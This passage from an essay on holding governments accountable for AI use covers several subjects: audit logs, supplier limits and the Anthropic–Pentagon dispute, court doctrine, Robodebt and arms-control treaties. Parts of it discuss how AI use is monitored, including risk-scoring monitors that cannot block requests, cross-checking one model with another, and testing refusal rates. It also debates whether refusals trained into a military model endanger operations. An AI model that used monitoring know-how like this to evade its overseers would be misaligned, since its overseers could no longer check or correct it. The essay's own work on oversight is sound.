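- the outcome, such as a mistaken identity or civilian deaths

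The agency will usually have to store the full log itself because the log contains secrets, but it could then alter entries that embarrass it. Engineers can make this detectable by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry causes a mismatch. If the agency sends the latest fingerprint to an outside overseer every day, it cannot secretly change earlier entries. The overseer also needs a legal right to open the entries.

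Fingerprints cannot reveal that someone failed to make an entry, which was the problem with the FBI's filters. To find such gaps, an overseer needs to compare the log with a count from another source. The data centre can report how many times the model ran, and the armed forces know how many missiles they fired. If the model ran 50,000 times and the log has 40,000 entries, the agency needs to explain the missing 10,000.

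Nobody can read every entry, so overseers have to choose which ones to check. Random samples are good at finding common faults. If one search in 100 is improper, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search. But if a single search out of 9,089 is a politician's attempt to spy on a rival, a sample of that size has only about a 3 per cent chance of including it.

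Automatic flags can find rare abuses, but they may also produce more false alarms than an overseer can check. Suppose an agency logs a million AI actions a day, ten of them abusive. A flagging tool that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the overseer's staff can examine 100 flags a day, they will find about one abuse a day. It would be better to start with a few clear triggers, such as any search for a legislator, a judge or a journalist. The 2024 law already does something similar by generally requiring the FBI to notify congressional leaders when it searches for a member of Congress.

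Officials can learn to avoid the triggers, especially if their own agency writes them, so the overseer should set some of the triggers and keep them secret. It should also check the work with a different model from the one that did it, because a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

A complete log is also dangerous because it lists everyone the government has looked up and everything its staff have asked an AI system. A foreign spy would want to steal it, and a president could search it to find an analyst who drafted a complaint to an inspector general. The agency could replace names with codes and leave the key with a court, which would release a name only for a stated reason. The law could keep staff's contacts with inspectors and Congress out of the log and require a record of everyone who reads the log.

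Deleting old log entries would limit the damage from theft or misuse, but it would also destroy evidence. The NSA's telegram collection ran for about 30 years before the Church Committee exposed it, so a log that deleted entries after five years would have lost most of the record. One compromise would be to delete personal details after a few years but permanently keep the number of searches, their legal basis and the names of the officials who approved them.

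## What companies and their employees can refuse

Judges and inspectors work from records that the agency keeps. The company that built the model has a different kind of power, because the agency needs its product. The company can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use the model, and stop selling to the agency.

These checks work fairly well on an ordinary customer. If a firm asks a commercial model to write malware, the model may refuse, the developer's software may flag the request, and the developer can close the account that day. On a classified network, the developer loses most of these checks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude that national security agencies use. Anthropic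 cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

| Supplier's check | With an ordinary customer | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The supplier can look for breaches and sue | The supplier will probably never learn of a breach |
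| Refusals trained into the model | They apply to every request, though users sometimes get round them | They still apply, but the agency can reject the model because of them |
| Monitoring | Software flags requests and staff review them | Only the agency can read the records |
| Refusal to sell | The supplier closes the account | The agency keeps the model it has but does not get the next one |

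A supplier that is not allowed to keep any data has a similar problem even when the AI runs on its own computers. It can check each request as it arrives, but mass surveillance consists of requests that look ordinary one at a time. An analyst who asks for a summary of one man's messages may have a warrant, and the supplier can't tell that this is one of a million such requests unless it keeps count.

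Refusing to sell the next model is a stronger threat than it sounds, because models become outdated quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas remarked at a May 2026 court hearing that AI would be "totally different" three months later.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

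That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

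During these talks an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Asking was about the only way Anthropic had left to monitor how the military used Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for calling the company a threat.

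On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The act gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

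About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

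### Two courts and two statutes

On March 9, Anthropic challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation challenged there while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

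On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute in her case, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The two limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and in his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

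The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the under-secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. His memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25. Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The statute at issue, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates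 Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it has what he called "noble intentions". He also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude altogether instead of reviewing each use separately.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should share the hostile sense of "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which come before it. Otherwise, she said, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's lawyers also think the ruling is broad, and that it could reach a software firm simply because the firm can cut off a customer who does not pay.

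The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, because officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Lin's finding looks strongest for the February announcements, which reached far beyond military systems. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his boycott. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion, which a contract dispute more plausibly explains.

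The appeals ruling most affects the one limit that still works on a classified network, which is training the model to follow the supplier's restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas stressed Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". The Pentagon has little to fear from a clause that a supplier cannot enforce, but if the supplier trains its model to respect the clause, the Pentagon gains a legal ground for excluding the supplier.

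Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different threat. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by late November.

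In California, the government had appealed an injunction Lin issued in March, but both sides asked for a pause until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal her August decision too. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on other agencies.

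### Who should set the limit

Voters can remove a president, but they can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument in April, saying that control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the defence department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. If one company may forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons, another might forbid its use in defending an ally its owners dislike.

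A more practical argument concerns soldiers' safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, that was a poor arrangement for a force under attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that remains part of a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses.

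Anthropic's defenders answer that refusing to sell on certain terms is not a veto. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. He also said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

They also doubt that the word "lawful" limits very much. ACLU and CDT (2026), a joint brief by two civil liberties groups, argues that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. For example, agencies can buy data about Americans from brokers. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. In both areas the government's lawyers usually decide what is lawful, because few cases reach a judge. Even a law-following AI would not refuse to assist with surveillance or autonomous weapons if the law permits the use.

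A supplier's limit is more dangerous when the buyer can't see it. If a company openly refuses to sell, the Pentagon knows what it lacks. Refusals trained into a model are harder to predict, because no set of tests covers every situation in which the model might refuse. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, but even thousands of successful trials can miss a rare failure. A supplier could reduce the danger by sharing the cases it used in training and stating which requests the model should refuse. That would make the limit safer for soldiers, but it wouldn't make the company a legitimate substitute for a legislature. Congress could settle the two disputed uses by statute, and its limits would then bind every supplier and every agency.

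### What one refusal is worth when rivals will sell

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow use for all lawful purposes, in line with Hegseth's January strategy. They bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared OpenAI staff involved.

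Amodei told his employees that this safety layer was "safety theater". He runs a competitor, but the weapons clause supports part of his complaint, because the department can change its own policy. The cloud arrangement has more substance because, if it works as OpenAI described, OpenAI can still block some requests, which Anthropic could not do on Claude Gov.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work before the February break. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its model for any lawful purpose. Under the reported terms, the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Neither company has published its full contract, so outsiders cannot compare the terms closely.

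A single company's refusal has less effect when its competitors can supply the same thing. Suppose five developers can supply a suitable model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a certain use. The chance that all five refuse is only about one in three. If each has an even chance of refusing, it falls to one in 32. The true chance may be lower still, because punishing one company discourages the rest from refusing. Anthropic estimated that the designation and related restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment.

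A refusal can still gain time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and during that period it depended on the company it had called a threat. A supplier has the most leverage when its model is clearly better than its rivals'. The NSA wanted Anthropic's Mythos, and it accepted a limit on the use of Americans' data in its revised contract. That leverage disappears once a competitor catches up, which may take only months.

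### Petitions and resignations

Employees can refuse to do work that their company has agreed to. In 2018 about 4,000 Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return of the same tensions.

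The employee protest at Google swayed the company but did not stop the Pentagon's project. Palantir took on much of the work, and planners later used its Maven system to draw up lists of targets in Iran. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Employees of both companies also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. By then OpenAI had strengthened its wording on surveillance. Staff pressure may have contributed, but customers and the press were criticising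 the company at the same time.

Developers compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, so a threat to leave carries more weight in AI than in most industries. Secrecy weakens that threat, because only employees with clearances know what a classified project does, and they may commit a crime if they publicly explain why they are resigning. Automation could weaken it further. If AI takes over much of a developer's research, managers will need fewer people who might object.

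### The atomic scientists

Scientists who built the first atomic bombs tried several kinds of refusal. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued without him. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project, and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first rejected published terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

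The scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have let serving officers hold senior posts in a new atomic agency and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, travelled to Washington and explained the physics to legislators and reporters. These associations merged into what is now the Federation of American Scientists.

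Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed a revised version on August 1, 1946. The Act put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians. The scientists won partly because Truman had come to favour civilian control. The armed forces kept a formal liaison committee, the Act imposed strict secrecy of its own, and the commission went on to build thousands of bombs.

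The campaign therefore changed who controlled the weapons but did little to limit them. It had advantages that Rotblat and Szilard had lacked: the war was over, the bomb was no longer secret, and the scientists could ask Congress for a specific change to a bill. AI employees who want a lasting limit may also do better to campaign for a statute than for a clause in their employer's contract, because a statute would also bind any competitor that takes over the contract. Google's staff could not bind whoever took over Maven.

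### Evidence that a supplier's limit works

Outsiders should give little weight to a supplier's announcement that its contract forbids some use. A tester with a security clearance could learn more by trying the version of the model that runs on the classified network. The supplier has reason to care how many forbidden requests the model refuses, and soldiers have reason to care how many allowed ones it blocks, so the tester could measure both. Suppose the tester sends 300 forbidden requests and 3,000 that come close to the limit but are allowed. If the model refuses 290 of the first group and 30 of the second, it stops about 97 per cent of these forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the allowed ones.

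Such a test cannot detect mass surveillance made up of requests that are harmless one at a time. To detect that, someone has to examine how the agency uses the model over months. The contract could give this task to an inspector with a security clearance, who would tell the supplier only whether the agency had kept to the terms. If the agency had broken them, the supplier could withhold its next model without learning any operational secrets. Congress would need a separate right to see the inspector's findings, because under Executive Order 14438 a contractor must alert the White House when a committee asks about its work.

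An overseer should also check what the agency did after a refusal. If the agency sent the same task to another company's model, the refusal kept the first company from taking part but didn't protect anyone else.

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a supplier learned of a breach and objected, and the agency stopped without punishing the supplier. No such case is public. The NSA's contract with Anthropic could produce one, but only if someone outside the agency can see how its analysts use Americans' data.

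## Imposing consequences when rules are broken

If an inspector finds that analysts have searched Americans' data unlawfully and nothing happens to anyone, the analysts learn that they can ignore the rule. Better logs and more inspectors would not change that, because analysts who were caught would still face no consequences. Such a system provides information but does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

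### From criticism to removal

The main consequences for US officials, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Consequence | Who can start it | How long it takes | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | A committee, auditor or newspaper | Days to months | Secrecy, or officials who don't care |
| Conditions on money | Congress | Up to a year, with the annual budget | A veto, or fear of cutting off the troops |
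| Refusal to confirm | A majority of the Senate | Weeks to months | The president can often use an acting official |
| Court order | A person whom the conduct harms | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Standing, state secrets and deference |
| Dismissal | The official's superiors | A day for a political appointee, months for a civil servant | The superior may have ordered the conduct |
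| Prosecution | The Justice Department | Years | Proof of intent, and presidential pardons |
| Impeachment | A majority of the House | Weeks to months | Two-thirds of the Senate must convict |
| Elections | Voters | Up to two years for the House, four for the president | Voters care about other things and may not know |

Anyone can criticise an agency, but dismissing or prosecuting its officials depends on people who answer to the president, and an impeachment conviction in the Senate usually requires votes from the president's own party. In a parliamentary system, legislators can remove the whole government through a no-confidence vote, but the majority that put it in office rarely wants to.

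The Iran arms scandal of the 1980s shows that even strong penalties can fail. In 1984 Congress barred US intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff helped fund them anyway, partly with money from secret arms sales to Iran. An independent prosecutor charged 14 people. A jury convicted Oliver North, who had run much of the operation, but in 1990 an appeals court set the verdict aside because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. A committee that wants both the facts and a conviction should therefore consult prosecutors before it grants anyone immunity. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of the other defendants, including a former defence secretary who had not yet stood trial.

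### Three obstacles in court

Federal judges in the United States can order an agency to stop unlawful conduct, but a person may sue only if the conduct has harmed her or is about to, a requirement called standing. Anthropic could easily show that the Pentagon's designation had harmed it, but people who suspect secret surveillance usually cannot show that it has harmed them or is about to.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, media organisations and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, on the day it became law. One of the lawyers represented Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom the US accuses of planning the September 11 attacks. The justices ruled five to four that the plaintiffs had to show that interception was "certainly impending". Interception would require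 the government to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in collecting the messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own messages among them. Even if each step were independent and 90 per cent likely, the chance of all five happening would be only about 59 per cent.

The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid interception, but the majority held that they could not create standing to sue by spending money because of a fear. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters that the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict from common sense. The majority also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue.

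A plaintiff who has standing can still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. Decades later it was declassified. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained nothing secret. In 2017 an appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had standing to sue over NSA surveillance because it communicates with so many people around the world. In 2021 the same court dismissed the case, ruling that the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

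Judges also defer to the executive on military matters, because they have less military expertise and less access to intelligence than commanders, and a mistaken order could cost soldiers' lives. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men over a 2012 drone strike they attributed to the United States. One of the dead was an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. The court held that judges may not second-guess such a strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but called congressional oversight "a joke". The same deference would probably keep courts from reviewing a strike that software recommended.

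### An unlawful search that nobody hears about

Suppose a US agency breaks the law by having a model read citizens' messages and list 500 people who might organise protests. One is a teacher. Its agents use the list only to decide whom to watch, and nobody charges her with anything.

If she never learns of the list, she has no reason to sue or complain. If she only suspects it exists, a court will probably reject her suit as speculation, as the Supreme Court did in *Clapper*. If a leaked document names her, she probably has standing, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. Intentional surveillance without legal authority can be a crime, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute officials of its own government.

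A duty to notify her would have allowed the case to continue. In *Clapper*, the justices pointed out that the government must notify people before it uses Section 702 evidence against them in court. Yet no criminal defendant received such a notice until October 2013, five years after the law passed. In the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who did receive one, a federal judge in Brooklyn held in a decision released in January 2025 that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for his messages. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

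The teacher would get no notice under this rule, since nobody uses the list in court. German law goes further by requiring intelligence services to tell people they were monitored once the monitoring has stopped, unless this would defeat its purpose, and an independent commission must approve any delay beyond a year. A similar US rule could cover anyone whom software singles out. Agencies would first have to be required to log each name the model picks, because they cannot notify people they have no record of choosing. Where notice would warn a real spy, the law could let an inspector bring the case instead.

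### When a weapon gives its commander no warning

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, international law can hold commanders criminally liable for their troops' crimes. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the troops, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes.

This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) points out that a war crime generally requires a person who acts intentionally or recklessly. A drone that destroys a village has no intentions, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent, and nobody can punish the drone. Human Rights Watch (2015) also concluded that commanders would escape liability in most cases.

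Even without that difficulty, the prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew. Malik and colleagues cite Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. In his case, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2004 that a commander must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that awareness of some risk is not enough. A commander may know that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 without any sign that it will hit an ambulance in a particular attack. The International Criminal Court can also convict a military commander who "should have known", but the United States, Russia and China are not members. Under either test, a commander may have no warning when a weapon picks and attacks a target within seconds.

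Some cases are easier to prosecute. Sending a weapon into a city when it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is reckless, and a commander who does so can face prosecution. A commander can also be prosecuted for doing nothing after learning that a weapon is about to commit a war crime. Incident records could help a prosecutor show, for example, that a commander had read about two earlier attacks on ambulances and kept using the same model. Commanders might then avoid reading the reports, so an army should require them to sign for each one.

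### Making the state liable

Crootof proposes making the state pay when no individual is guilty. She uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible, after tort law, which compensates people for accidents and other wrongs. For autonomous weapons, she wants strict liability, meaning that the state pays even if it took reasonable care. A negligence rule would leave the cost of a faultless accident with the victims instead of the state that chose to use the weapon. The state can also afford to pay, and it decides how carefully to test the weapon and how often to use it.

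Crootof thinks states resist moral blame more than they resist paying. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. Eight years later the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

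Payment is a weak deterrent for a rich state, though. If a weapon wrongly killed 50 people and the state paid $200,000 for each, it would owe $10 million, less than 0.02% of the roughly $55 billion the Pentagon sought for its autonomous warfare group in 2027. Victims would also need a court or commission with authority over the state, and states seldom accept one. Under strict liability, families would at least not have to prove what happened inside classified software. Crootof intends it to work alongside criminal law.

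### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Governments have faced serious consequences for using faulty automated systems in civilian life. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a system called Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The software assumed she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden income and to owe money.

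The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million, which it promised to refund, and paid another A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, then found information the settlement had not taken into account, SBS reports. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages about A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

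Taxpayers bore this cost, while the officials responsible mostly escaped punishment. In 2021 the court found that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the system was unlawful. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in 2023. It at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions, as Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It began an investigation in 2025 and found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent overseer, during an inquiry into Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal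 court under a rule similar to one that had benefited Oliver North.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over a childcare benefits scandal on January 15, 2021, two months before a scheduled election, as DW's *Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal* (2021) reports. Tax officials, who used a risk-scoring algorithm, had made parents repay all their childcare benefit, sometimes over tiny mistakes. They gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because of their dual nationality, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and stayed in office.

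Affected Dutch households can get up to €30,000, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*. The ministry assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had received none. It may have wrongly compensated 20,000 parents as a result, NL Times (2026) reports. Better records would have protected both the victims and public money.

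The victims in these civilian cases got a remedy partly because they knew they had been harmed. They learned from a letter which agency was demanding money and how much, so they could easily prove their loss, and the authorities could hardly claim that the method was a military secret. Most victims lived in the country and could complain to their own representatives. In Australia, so many people had the same claim that a law firm took the case on a no-win, no-fee basis.

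Australia's treatment of Afghan civilians is a sharp contrast. A military inquiry found credible information that its forces had unlawfully killed 39 people. In 2024 Australia opened a compensation scheme that does not require a criminal conviction. By June 2026 the scheme had received 105 online applications and ruled 45 ineligible, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Has Yet to Pay Afghan War Victims Compensation*. By October nobody had reportedly been paid. The scheme rejected one man, who says he lost an eye in an Australian operation in 2006, because the inquiry had not covered the incident.

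### What the 2026 elections change

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats at least 258 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. From January 3, 2027, their committee chairs can issue subpoenas and hold public hearings without Republican votes. Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, has already sent 12 notices telling recipients to preserve documents on subjects including the Trump family's business interests and alleged misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026). Military AI is not prominent among the party's announced priorities, but Democrats have promised to examine the Iran war and, according to Legal 500, Pentagon contracts.

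The new Senate majority can also reject nominees, including the first commander of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, without any Republican votes. Either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill, and CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* reports that Democrats could withhold money to pressure officials to testify. Government funding runs out on December 11, and the incoming chair of the Senate's spending committee prefers a short extension into the new year. If the parties cannot agree, the Pentagon may get a year of stopgap funding, which normally prevents it from starting new programmes but lets existing ones continue.

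Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that means 11 Republican senators and as many as 32 Republican representatives. The House could impeach Trump with Democratic votes alone, but convicting him would also take 11 Republican senators.

Officials may also ignore subpoenas, and companies with federal contracts must now consult the White House before they answer Congress. The House can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can sue instead, but that is slow. It sued for the testimony of Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in August 2019 and got it in June 2021. A similar suit filed in early 2027 might not produce testimony until Trump is about to leave office.

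Putting conditions on funding could work faster, because the president needs the spending bill too. For example, Congress could withhold half of the new command's budget until the Pentagon hands over its report on the Minab school strike.

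## Checking between states

A legislature can withhold money only if it is free to defy the government. China's National People's Congress has never voted down a government budget, and no Chinese body outside the Communist Party's control is responsible for examining the army's AI. Another state may be the most independent overseer of a military AI programme like China's. It has its own intelligence services, and the officials it watches cannot dismiss it. It can also respond to what it finds by imposing sanctions, halting chip sales or building more weapons of its own.

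However, foreign governments act mostly to protect themselves. The United States has strong reasons to learn whether Chinese drones can attack without a human order, but much weaker reasons to bargain over how Chinese police search citizens' messages. American spies who discovered such a search might keep quiet to protect their source. Checking between states therefore works better for weapons and very large AI projects than for domestic surveillance or a coup.

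### What earlier weapons treaties could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, an early member of the treaty, had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. Together with the army's institutes, it employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials who doubted this explanation could not disprove it. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989.

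In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would miss violations, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets. Both objections apply to AI, because the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model.

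Nuclear inspectors have something easier to count, because a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared material and checks them with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Iraq still hid an enrichment programme from the agency until 1991, because inspectors had mostly visited the sites Iraq declared. Many states have since given inspectors wider access.

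The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deliberately leaves another gap in nuclear inspections by requiring them only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA and keep their military sites closed. An AI treaty on this model would inspect countries with little military AI and exempt the leading programmes.

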